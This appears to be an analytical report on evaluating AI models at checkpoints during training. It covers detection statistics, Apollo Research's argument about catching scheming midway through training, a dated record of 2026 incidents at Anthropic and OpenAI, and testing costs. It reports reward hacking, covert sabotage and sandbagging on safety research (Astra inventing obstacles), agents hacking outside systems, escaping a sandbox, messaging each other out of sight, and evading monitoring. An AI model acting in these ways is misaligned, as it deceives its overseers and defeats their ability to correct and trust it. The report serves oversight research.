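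False alarms also add up over a training run. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Anthropic's automated audit scores several dozen measures. A company that compared 40 such measures at six checkpoints would make 240 comparisons and should expect about 12 false alarms at the same 5% level. If every alarm stopped training, the company would soon look for ways to make its tests less sensitive.

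The developer could apply a stricter standard to each test. Ten tests at the 0.5% significance level have only about a 5% chance of producing any false alarm, but each then needs about 2,660 tasks to keep its 80% power. It might be better to repeat any test that raises an alarm, using fresh tasks. Over ten tests, the chance that any false alarm is confirmed by the repeat is about 2.5%. But the chance of confirming a real 5-point change falls from 80% to 64%, so the developer should take precautions while it waits for the second result. A rule could require closer monitoring after the first alarm and a pause only after the second.

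### Whether hidden aims show up midway

According to Apollo Research, testing checkpoints could reveal scheming even if the finished model passes every test. A scheming model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities. Testers would miss it only if it chose carefully when to misbehave and they could not follow its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do outside the tests. Apollo argues that both conditions are more likely to hold at the end of training than in the middle.

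This argument depends on scheming developing during training, but a model could conceivably start scheming only later, while working on a task. Apollo doubts that scheming that began this late could be both consistent and hard to detect. The model would need a stable goal that it pursued in every conversation and an accurate idea of how its developer monitors it, and Apollo does not think it could work these out by reasoning alone. This is plausible for current models, but it becomes less certain as models keep longer memories and read more about how companies monitor them.

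Apollo then has to show that testers could see the scheming at some point. In the scenario it considers most likely, reinforcement learning on long tasks teaches the model to plan towards goals. On some tasks, acting on a bad goal would earn the model less reward. It learns to behave well on those tasks to protect the goal, and training rewards it for doing so. At first this takes deliberate thought, some of which should appear in the model's written reasoning.

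There is some evidence for this step. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported models that reason during training about how a grader will score them. Apollo also cites an experiment in which a model that learned reward hacking later attempted sabotage and faked good behaviour. The wider misbehaviour made the problem easier to notice. But reasoning about a grader is very different from scheming, since a model can pursue a high score without any hidden long-term aim.

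Apollo considers two other routes. In the first, post-training might bring out a misaligned character that the model absorbed from its pretraining data. Apollo expects such a model to misbehave clumsily at first, which would reveal the misalignment. In the second, scheming might develop during pretraining, before the model writes out any reasoning. Apollo thinks this is very unlikely but concedes that checkpoint tests probably wouldn't catch it without much better tools for studying a model's inner workings.

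The argument also requires the signs of scheming to fade by the end of training. Training penalises misbehaviour that the developer notices, so a scheming model would learn which situations are risky and become more cautious. Its written reasoning might also become less revealing. Developers often penalise long reasoning, which encourages a model to stop writing out steps that have become easy, and training it to sound helpful and harmless may change how it words its reasoning.

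Apollo reports that, in one set of its tests, GPT-5.6 mentioned less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested, which is possible evidence that such mentions fade during training. Apollo suspects that GPT-5.6 recognises these tests so easily that it no longer needs to say so. That may be right, but a model that noticed tests less often would produce the same result, and the comparison is between two finished models, not two checkpoints from one run. Apollo also says that reasoning about graders appears to increase throughout training, which suggests the opposite trend.

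Pachocki expects models to become more aware of evaluations and training as they improve, and expects the main current methods of checking alignment to become less reliable. If this awareness also grows during a single training run, an earlier checkpoint should behave more naturally in a test than a later one. Testers could check this by giving each checkpoint two versions of the same task, one of them obviously a test, and seeing whether the difference in behaviour grows from one checkpoint to the next.

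Apollo says it is very uncertain but considers it more than about 50% likely that scheming, if it arose, would be detectable during post-training and much harder to detect afterwards. If these two claims were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 71% for both to have a 50% chance of being true. Given the evidence, 71% seems a little high for the claim that scheming would become much harder to detect, but even a much lower probability would justify some checks during training, because tests of the finished model would offer little protection if that happened.

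Developers could test part of the argument now by training a model to hide an aim, saving checkpoints along the way, and seeing whether testers who don't know the model's history can find the aim midway through training and at the end. A model trained this way might differ from one that developed its aim naturally, but the results would still be better evidence than a comparison between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

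The developer saves copies of the model during training, so testers can go back afterward and examine it as it was on day 20, for example. Testing after training is early enough if the harm would happen only after release. In that case, the essential requirement is to keep a reasonable number of dated checkpoints until someone has examined them. Tests on fixed days matter more when a model could do harm during training.

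Checkpoint tests may also miss some hidden problems that other records would reveal. Apollo describes a developer that trains a model to secretly serve a particular person, perhaps only when its input contains a certain phrase. A tester is unlikely to guess the phrase at any checkpoint, but it probably appears in the training data, so finding this kind of problem requires access to that data rather than more frequent tests.

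### When the test becomes a target

A developer that keeps trying repairs until the model passes a test has turned the test into a training target, even if it never trains on the test directly. This is dangerous because a repair can hide a problem instead of solving it.

Suppose a test detects a real flaw in a model, and each attempted repair has a 30% chance of removing the flaw, a 10% chance of only hiding it from the test, and a 60% chance of changing nothing. Each repair then has a 40% chance of making the model pass, and a quarter of that chance comes from hiding the flaw. If the developer keeps trying repairs until the model passes, there is a 25% chance that the flaw is still there, even if the developer acted in good faith.

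Written reasoning is especially vulnerable to this. Many developers avoid rewarding or punishing it directly, so that it remains a useful record of why the model acts as it does. But a developer that finds alarming reasoning can train the model on examples of more pleasant reasoning, test again and repeat. Apollo argues that enough rounds of this become hard to distinguish from training against the reasoning directly. It fully expects that a developer would do one more round before release if the final version still produced incriminating reasoning.

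More frequent tests give a developer more opportunities to do this, so a mandate could make the finished model harder to judge. But some repairs are much safer than others. If a faulty grader has been rewarding cheating, the developer can remove the cause by fixing the grader and returning to a checkpoint from before the cheating began, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in February. Adding new examples to cover up the behaviour leaves the faulty grader's effects in the model and may only teach it when not to cheat.

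Keeping some tests out of the repair process also helps. In the example above, a second test that the developer never used to guide its repairs might catch 80% of the hidden flaws. A model that passed both tests would then have about a 6% chance of still having the flaw, down from 25%. Once the developer starts making repairs in response to the second test, that test is no longer separate and the tester needs a third.

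An outside evaluator could protect such tests by reporting only that the model failed, without revealing the scenarios. Withholding them would also make honest repairs harder, because the developer could not see what went wrong. One compromise is to release the details of a failed test and then retire it, which is practical only if evaluators can write new tests quickly.

A company that would face restrictions if its model proved too good at AI research has a reason to make the model do badly on capability tests. Apollo describes how a developer could train a model to underperform unless it saw a secret phrase. Required checkpoint tests might catch this if testers had results from before that training and noticed an unexplained fall in scores. Testers should therefore investigate surprising drops as seriously as surprising gains.

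A rule that only required the developer to fix every failure would encourage quick repairs that make the test pass. A better rule would require the developer to look for the cause, record its changes, and then pass a test it had not used in making the repair.

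## Whether findings during training have changed decisions

A requirement to test during training would add little if developers already acted promptly on the problems they find. Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed a model's training because of something they noticed partway through, but both have also overlooked or dismissed clear signs of trouble. The widest halts to training came only after models had reached computers outside the company.

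| Date | Signal | How it came to light | Time to respond | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 obeyed harmful instructions | Tests of checkpoints | Not published | Further training before release |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos Preview was gaming its rewards | Monitoring | About three days | Anthropic discarded three days of training |
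| April 2026 | Faulty training tasks outpaced the Anthropic staff who checked them | Review of training tasks | Not published | A month-long freeze on changes to the tasks |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | Incident | Eight days to notice, then immediate restrictions | A two-week pause in reinforcement learning |
| July–August 2026 | Anthropic's models entered real systems during outside tests | Incident | Weeks at most after discovery | A pause of several weeks in higher-risk training tasks |
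| August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold | Test of a model in development | Same day | Stricter security and monitoring, with some training on hold |
| September 2026 | An OpenAI research model escaped a training sandbox | Incident | Hours for that run, up to five days for the wider pause | A pause in training until October 1 |

### Repairs during Anthropic's training runs

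Checkpoint tests led Anthropic to change Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) reports that early snapshots readily followed harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text that sets up a conversation before the user joins. Apollo Research tested one of these snapshots and advised against using it inside or outside the company because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left a set of relevant examples out of training and largely fixed the problem in later versions.

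A test of the finished model would probably have found such an obvious problem too, but Anthropic would then have had to either delay the release or rush the repair.

Monitoring revealed the problem that led to the February rollback of Mythos Preview. In some training tasks, the model was told that a reviewer would read its work, and Anthropic explains that it got into the habit of addressing this reviewer, even in tasks that mentioned none. The rollback covered three days, so Anthropic must have noticed and acted within about three days of the model learning the habit.

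A scheduled test would usually have taken longer to catch the problem. With tests every 20 days, the average delay would be 10 days even if every test detected it, and undoing the damage would mean discarding 10 days of training instead of three. A developer facing that loss might prefer to keep going and try to train the habit out of the model, which could hide the habit without removing it.

By spring, Anthropic was creating reinforcement learning environments (training tasks with their tools and graders) faster than it could vet them. A person had to rule on every environment that the automated review flagged, and faults were accumulating. Anthropic had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

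In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month and rebuilt the system behind them. Every environment that staff fixed had to pass a new review before another training run could use it. During the freeze Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. The freeze did not stop training as a whole, though it must have delayed work on new tasks.

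That 10% consists of environments that earlier checks had let through or failed to fix. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, so most of the model's training probably took place before the overhaul.

Anthropic deliberately gave a model extra training on 80 flawed environments, in which models had cheated or could easily have done so. In tests afterwards, the model was willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. It also tried repeatedly to get round monitoring so that it could cheat. It had not misbehaved to that degree before the extra training. An ordinary run mixes faulty environments with many sound ones, so the effect on Mythos Preview may have been much milder.

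Anthropic also changed its priorities that spring because it judged that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that its own use of AI agents had outgrown its controls. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, took some researchers off pretraining and reinforcement learning, and stopped developing most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. These changes began more than three months before Anthropic reported its July incidents.

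### Two reasons to slow down at OpenAI

OpenAI slowed its training in the summer because of the Hugging Face break-in and because of tests of Astra. The two had different effects.

After the break-in, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided task by task what could resume. It also quarantined the weights of the research model behind most of the activity and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Staff used the time to strengthen the training environment, test its defences by attacking them, and extend monitoring.

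OpenAI got the result from Astra on August 7, 18 days after it connected its own models to the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after internal tests the company could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. That day OpenAI began to require monitoring whenever anyone used Astra with tools. It had previously required monitoring only for training and evaluation. It also applied its strictest security standard to all work on Astra. On August 18 a significant number of training and testing jobs were still on hold because they did not meet that standard.

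This is the best evidence that a test of an unfinished model can interrupt its development. It was a checkpoint evaluation in the ordinary sense, because OpenAI continued to train versions of Astra afterwards. As its framework required, OpenAI slowed development until it had adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the slowdown as possibly the first public example of a leading developer holding back a model specifically over cyber concerns.

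Why OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold is less clear. In August the company mentioned the break-in and the Astra result together. On September 1 it attributed the two-week pause to the break-in alone, and said it had held back larger runs for future versions of Astra while it set higher standards for their training environment. It restarted the large run on August 28, four days before it announced that Astra was indeed Critical, and was still holding back some smaller experiments. The company therefore treated the rating as a reason to train Astra more securely, which did not require stopping permanently.

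Nobody can know whether the Astra result would have had the same effect without the break-in. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports that OpenAI tightened controls in June as its models neared the top threshold for biology. This is only a partial precedent, because tightening controls is a smaller step than delaying training. By August 7 OpenAI was also already rebuilding its research security, which made it easier than at most times to demand stricter conditions for one more model.

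### The September pause

Staff stopped the training run involved in the September 20 escape within hours, but the wider pause seems to have come later. An Associated Press article carried by KQED dates the decision to pause to Friday, September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents on US government websites from the summer. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives the escape as the reason. The escape and the disclosure may both have contributed, since they came in the same week.

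OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it expected to have to pause again as AI develops. 卜 reports that OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models on October 1. The pause lasted six days if it began on September 25, or 11 days if it began with the escape. OpenAI set the condition for resuming and decided when it had met that condition.

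### Anthropic's unannounced pause

Anthropic's summer pause was narrower than OpenAI's and became public only when it was mostly over. After its July incidents, Anthropic suspended training of its unreleased models in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, report that the company wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. By August 31, most of this training had resumed. Some environments still needed human review, and others needed an improved version of the new classifier.

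Anthropic's pause is hard to reconcile with its public position at the time. On August 19, Axios reported the company's view that its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some training too. That pause lasted several weeks and had mostly ended by August 31, so it was probably still under way on August 19 or had only just ended. Anthropic may have meant that it saw no need for a general halt, which would be consistent with pausing some training. Even so, outsiders comparing the two companies that week did not know about Anthropic's pause, which was important to the comparison.

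Tests run by outside organisations prompted the pause, not a problem in a training run. Anthropic applied the lesson to training because it had relied too heavily on a single layer of defence and its riskier training environments might have had similar weaknesses.

### Findings, incidents and outside pressure

Anthropic's rollback and freeze in February and April show that a developer will sometimes give up training time in response to its own findings. Public pressure cannot explain these decisions, because there had been no scandal and the company did not describe them publicly until August 31. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to act, since customers do not want a model that fills its answers with excuses to an imaginary reviewer.

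By August AI companies were under a lot of pressure. More than a thousand AI company employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, and members of Congress were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident in the last week of the month, and that other states had asked the company to preserve documents. Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the two companies' pauses as a direct result of the letter. She also notes that both companies were reportedly preparing for trillion-dollar stock market listings, which gave them reason to look careful without falling behind.

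The dates suggest the letter was not the original cause. OpenAI restricted its research clusters immediately after it discovered the break-in, about a week before the letter appeared on July 28. The subpoena came after OpenAI had announced its pause. Pressure may still have affected how long the pauses lasted and whether the companies announced them. Pressure is a more plausible cause of the wider pause in September, which reportedly came within hours of bad publicity.

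Findings made during training have mostly led to repairs, while halts have followed incidents. The main exception is Astra, where a test result led to a halt, but that result came less than three weeks after OpenAI discovered a serious incident. Developers have good reasons to respond more strongly to an incident than to a test score, because an incident proves that the safeguards failed and a score only suggests that they might. But a company that stops training only after an incident has already exposed someone else to harm.

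### Signs that companies missed or dismissed

Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack until late in training. It then began building tools to catch such behavior sooner, first a few classifiers and eventually an automated review of every environment before and during a training run. That earlier failure may partly explain the quick rollback of Mythos Preview.

OpenAI had a more serious failure with the research model that drove the Hugging Face break-in. After the incident, OpenAI used its latest monitoring methods to review millions of rollouts from past training and tests. In one run that contributed to the model, it found that attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding computer systems had increased over time, especially when the tools for a task were missing or broken. Some of these attempts earned a reward, so training could reinforce the behaviour. Agents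 sent each other unauthorised messages at a fairly constant rate throughout the run, but serious cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

OpenAI measured these trends only in retrospect, though it says it had been monitoring the written reasoning in many of its frontier training runs before the incident. Either its monitors did not cover this run, or they covered it and nobody acted on the trend. The second would be worse, because more monitoring would not have solved the problem.

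Staff had also seen some of the behaviour themselves. Around May 26 an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert about related activity in a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant. They closed the weaknesses they had found and let the hacking tests resume on July 7, but agents were back on the internet a day later.

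The team made this observation 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. It mattered for training as well as security, because the agents that set up a new message board in July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board was in use. OpenAI concedes in its summary of the investigation that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the longer technical report it writes only that they "could have".

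The outside evaluator METR (2026) had also given a warning on June 26, when it reported catching GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. OpenAI included this model in the July hacking tests, and there is no public sign that METR's result led it to tighten the tests' containment. METR had been assessing the model for release, so the people who read its report may have had no contact with the people who ran the sandbox.

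At Anthropic, reviewers sometimes dismissed correctly flagged environments as false positives, which left faulty tasks in training for longer than necessary. This is an easy mistake to make when many flags are false. Suppose a company has 1,000 environments, 100 of them faulty, and its monitor flags 90% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. Reviewers then receive 180 flags, half of them false. If they wrongly dismiss a fifth of the 90 correct flags, 18 faulty environments return to training, in addition to the 10 that the monitor missed. Anthropic has responded by tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

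OpenAI found another kind of failure in GPT-6 Astra, after it had expanded its monitoring. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on November 4, OpenAI reported that the model did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when it was presented as research to make models more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap.

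The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The company linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts but did not find the exact cause. OpenAI thinks the model would arguably have been right to openly refuse some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. Instead, it accepted the work and did it badly, so researchers could have drawn false conclusions from the results.

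Two months earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, with some justification. OpenAI had used the hardest tasks from the Hugging Face incident to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did. But the test was designed to detect the kind of failure OpenAI had just experienced, and Astra turned out to have a different one.

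### Which of these a scheduled test would have caught

| Problem | Would a scheduled checkpoint test have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking in Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Probably, with tasks that tempt a model to cheat |
| More attacks on surrounding systems during OpenAI's run | Probably, with a kind of test that OpenAI built only afterwards |
| Serious unauthorised communication between agents | Probably not, because it was rare and involved several agents |
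| Agent activity that OpenAI's staff saw in May | Staff already knew, so another test might have changed nothing |
| Correct flags that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed | No, though it might have revealed the habits that faulty tasks taught |
| Astra's weaker work on safety research | Only with a large test designed to look for it |

A common tendency takes only a few tests to find. If a model attacks the surrounding systems in 56% of attempts, the chance of seeing no attack in the first five is less than 2%. A hundred attempts at each checkpoint would show roughly how fast the rate was rising. The research model's rate might have been different from GPT-5.6 Sol's, but that model drove most of the July activity, so its rate probably was not low. However, OpenAI designed this test after the break-in, when it knew what to look for. A schedule would have set a date for the test in May or June,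 but OpenAI would still have had to think of the test.

Rare behaviour is much harder to catch. If it occurs in one attempt in 10,000, an audit of 2,300 sessions has only about a 21% chance of encountering it. A test that runs one copy of the model alone cannot show it sharing data with other copies. Monitoring the whole training run is better suited to this problem, provided someone looks at the trend.

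Astra's underperformance falls in between. To tell a 10% completion rate from a 16% one, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, testers would need about 490 independent items for each way of presenting the work. If the gap was only three points halfway through training, they would have needed about 2,200 for each. Matched tasks would reduce both numbers. A large developer could run a test this large, but someone would first have to suspect that the model treated safety research differently from other work.

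In May, OpenAI had no rule about whom staff had to tell of such an observation or who could stop the run. It has since started to write one. The company is introducing thresholds for reinforcement learning that determine whether staff must contain a problem immediately, correct it during the run, or fix it before the next one. It is also clarifying who may stop a run and approve its restart, and is extending its tests for misaligned behaviour to intermediate checkpoints, including those it uses only for research. OpenAI has voluntarily adopted a form of checkpoint evaluation, although its report gives no dates for the tests and no figures for the thresholds.

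Accidental training on a model's written reasoning calls for a different kind of check, because the mistake might even improve the results of a test that relies on reading that reasoning. Anthropic traced its own case to misconfigurations in its training system, and an automatic check of the system's settings would catch such a mistake far sooner than a test of the model.

### What outsiders could check

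OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face incident, but not the training that preceded it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company over three visits. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, but had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

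OpenAI set the period for the investigation, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts were from July 7 or later. The terms excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI had responded. The investigators also could not query the main model involved. They therefore could not confirm that cheating and serious unauthorised communication had increased during the run, and those findings still depend on OpenAI's own analysis.

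The review seems to have been fairly open within its limits. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back to look at more data, and METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

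Outside review of a training problem is possible on a smaller scale. OpenAI published an analysis of a case in which it had accidentally graded models' chain of thought (CoT), their written reasoning, during reinforcement learning. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. Reviewing a company's own account is easier to arrange than access to a whole training run, but it cannot reveal problems that the company left out.

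Nearly all the known cases come from the companies' own disclosures, so outsiders don't know how often a finding during training changes a decision. Suppose a company finds 20 worrying results, acts on five, and later publishes those five and one that it ignored. The public would see a response rate of 83%, when the true rate was 25%. The published rate could also be too low, because companies have little reason to announce routine repairs.

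The disclosures also come late. Anthropic described its February rollback about six months afterwards. OpenAI described what its staff saw in May about three months afterwards, when Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. Most of what is known concerns these two companies. Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system during a test, but that alone does not show whether Meta changed the model's training. Estimating how often findings change decisions would require a dated record of each problem a developer noticed and what it did in response, like the log that Apollo wants outside reviewers to see.

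## What frequent testing costs in compute, staff time and delay

A developer pays for every round of checkpoint tests, including the rounds that find nothing. It has to prepare the checkpoint, run the tests and pay experts to interpret the results. If training stops in the meantime, it also pays for thousands of idle chips. The total is

cost = n(P + R + A) + D × I,

where n is the number of rounds, P, R and A are the costs of preparation, running and analysis in each round, D is the total number of days that training waits, and I is the cost of leaving the hardware idle for a day. The last term is easy to overlook because it isn't part of any testing budget, but for a large run it can exceed the rest of the total many times over.

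### What it costs to run the tests

Many of the public cost figures come from researchers who test released models at list prices. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models through nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each, and used about 115,000 tokens apiece. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through eight such benchmarks at roughly $800.

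Individual tests can cost much more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists costs of up to $2,829 for one pass through GAIA, a test of general assistants, and about $9,500 for PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine learning papers. Spending more does not guarantee a higher score. On one web benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 to run scored 40%, while another that cost $171 scored 42%.

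Hugging Face estimates that attempting each task eight times would raise the $40,000 cost to about $320,000. It wants the repeats because an agent that succeeds once often fails the next time, and customers need reliable work. Safety testers need them because an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

Testers also have to let the model work for longer. In March 2026, the AI Security Institute published results suggesting that tests with modest compute limits understate what models can do in cyber tasks. It has since tried large compute budgets in other fields, including software engineering and healthcare, and warns that tests with the usual limits may now miss substantial gains. A test with too little compute can therefore give a falsely low score even if the tester chose the right tasks.

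The most expensive tests involve people. Human-uplift studies compare novices who have the model's help with novices who don't. The Frontier Model Forum calls these studies "extremely resource intensive" but gives no price. For example, paying 100 participants $50 an hour for 40 hours would cost $200,000, excluding laboratory space and supervision. With 50 people in each group and a success rate near 50%, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more. The Forum suggests using such studies periodically to judge the risk from current models in general, which would exclude them from checkpoint testing.

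### A worked example

Meta used 16,384 chips for Llama 3. Hugging Face prices an H100, a common training chip, at $2.50 an hour, so a cluster of that size would cost about $983,000 a day (I in the formula), or $59 million for a 60-day run. That is near the low end of the $50 million to $100 million that Hugging Face gives as the cost of training a frontier model.

The light round consists of automated tests in hacking, biology and AI research. Each area has 1,570 tasks, enough to detect a five-point change from a 50% pass rate. If each attempt uses as many tokens as Kapoor and colleagues' attempts did, the round uses about 540 million tokens. *TraceBench* (2026) lists a price of $30 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At that price for every token, the round would cost about $16,000. This is probably an overestimate, because input tokens are cheaper and developers don't pay list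 prices to run their own models.

The full assessment uses the same tasks but allows eight attempts at each and ten times as many tokens per attempt. The tenfold token budget and all the figures for preparation and staff are assumptions.

| Cost per round | Light round | Full assessment | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation (P) | $10,000 | $60,000 | 4,000 or 24,000 chip-hours of extra training |
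| Running (R) | $16,000 | $1.3 million | One short attempt per task, or eight long ones |
| Analysis (A) | $8,000 | $200,000 | Two people for two days, or ten for two weeks, at $10,000 per person per week |
| Total | $34,000 | $1.56 million | |

Companies' old trigger rules would have required between two and six tests as compute grew a hundredfold. The example uses six and assumes that a light round takes one day and a full assessment takes two weeks. Two weeks is the upper end of the Frontier Model Forum's usual range for a model near a threshold of concern.

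| Six rounds | Training continues during tests | Training waits for each result |
|---|---|---|
| Light | $0.2 million | $6.1 million |
| Full | $9.4 million | $92 million |

Idle hardware accounts for about 97% of the cost of stopping for light tests and 90% of the cost of stopping for full ones. Waiting for six full assessments would add 84 days to a 60-day run. The cluster costs about $41,000 an hour, so the developer would lose as much in 50 minutes of waiting as it spends on an entire round of light tests.

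If training continues, running the tests is the largest cost of a full assessment. This result depends heavily on the tenfold token budget. With an ordinary budget, the cost of running the tests (R) falls to $130,000, the whole assessment costs $390,000, and the experts' time is the largest cost.

A bigger cluster makes stopping more expensive without raising the price of most tests. With 100,000 chips, each day of waiting would cost $6 million, but the experts would cost the same. The idle term would overstate the loss for a developer that followed the advice of Shevlane and colleagues and had other work ready for the chips, because that work would recover part of it. The formula can also understate the loss, because it leaves out sales that a company loses by releasing its model later.

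Even for light tests, the developer still has to choose its checkpoints carefully. A two-month run might save roughly 2,600 checkpoints, and a light round of tests on each would cost $88 million in total, more than the training itself. With small models, it takes fewer checkpoints for testing to cost more than training. Pythia, a family of open models, has 154 public checkpoints for each model, and research cited by Hugging Face found that testing them all could cost more than pretraining.

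### Testing while training continues

Apollo Research argues that checkpoint tests avoid the main practical objection to testing before release, which is that it causes delay. Testers cannot start on a finished model until training is nearly over, but they can examine a checkpoint while training continues. Apollo therefore does not expect its assessments to slow release schedules.

The model keeps changing while the experts work, which weakens this argument. In the example, a full assessment that starts on day 50 would finish on day 64, four days after training ended. Full assessments every ten days would also overlap, so the developer would need a second team. Parallel testing therefore suits light tests better than full ones, at least late in a run.

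A result may also come too late because nobody who receives it can stop the run. The Frontier Model Forum says that the people who decide what to do with results typically have enough authority to make "go/no-go decisions" about continuing training. If they lack that authority, testing in parallel with training causes little delay partly because the results have little effect on the run. For example, a developer could receive an alarming result on day 30, discuss it for a month while training continues, and finish the run on time.

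Pausing training to wait for a test result never costs the developer less than continuing. A two-week pause costs $13.8 million whatever the result. If training continues, the developer loses that amount only if the result is bad enough that it discards the two weeks of work. If the chance of such a result is 10%, the average loss is about $1.4 million. The only reason to pause is therefore to prevent the harm a dangerous model could do before the result arrives.

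Preventing that harm might justify the cost, depending on how likely and severe it is. If 10% of assessments find something serious, and in 5% of those cases continuing would lead to an accident before the result came in, waiting would prevent one accident per 200 assessments, at a net cost of about $2.5 billion. That is far too much to spend on preventing another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but perhaps not on preventing a catastrophe with many deaths. A developer making this choice alone would tend to wait too rarely, because it pays for the delay while other people would suffer much of the harm.

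A developer has less disruptive options between stopping the whole run and letting it continue unchanged. It could suspend only the tasks in which the model runs code or uses tools, or pause for a few hours for a light test and stop for longer only if the result is bad. It could also withhold the new version from staff, as Anthropic did for 24 hours with Mythos Preview. Staff lose some time with a useful tool, but the training chips keep running.

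### What early detection can save

Finding a fault early can reduce the training that has to be redone. If a fault is equally likely to begin on any day and the developer has to go back to where it began, six evenly spaced tests cut the average loss from 30 days of training to five. The 25 days saved are worth $24.6 million on the example cluster.

Six light rounds would then be worthwhile if they had even a 1% chance of catching such a fault, while six full assessments would need a chance of about 38%. Both figures are too favourable to testing because they assume that nobody would otherwise notice the fault before training ended. Anthropic's monitoring led it to discard only three days of Mythos Preview's training, so tests every ten days would have saved nothing in that case.

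Preventing an incident could save more than the tests cost. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the July break-in. Even the lower figure is about 20 times the cost of six light rounds. The estimate excludes the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the engineering work, which OpenAI says brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A checkpoint test would have saved this money only if OpenAI had already thought to test for attacks on the surrounding systems.

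A full assessment during training might also shorten the one before release. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers are exploring whether they can thoroughly assess a checkpoint close to the final version, then use automated measurements to confirm that the model has not changed too much since. This could cut the wait before release by up to two weeks. The Forum says the technique is not yet reliable, so a developer that relied on it now might have to repeat the assessment anyway.

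Apollo accepts that finding a broken reward model a few days earlier could save a developer significant money, but it is sceptical of promoting outside assessments on that basis. Developers already look for faults that damage their products, and they know their own systems better than any outsider. Outsiders are more useful for finding hidden aims in a model, because finding them would leave the developer with an expensive repair and no immediate gain. The savings are a good reason for a company to test voluntarily, but they do little to justify a legal requirement.

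### What OpenAI's 20% measures

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, and says the figure varies substantially between workloads. Inference means running a model to produce output, such as a rollout, rather than updating its weights.

The 20% estimate is relative to the computation used for the monitored inference, not to all of training or, as eWeek describes it, "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster". Because monitoring is added to the original work, even a cluster that ran only monitored inference would spend just a sixth of its computation on monitoring. A real training run also includes a lot of computation that the figure does not cover, since pretraining produces no rollouts and reinforcement learning involves updating the weights as well as generating attempts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost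 on its new AI safety monitoring*, the new system covers only training and evaluation with tools for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above, apart from its wider use with Astra.

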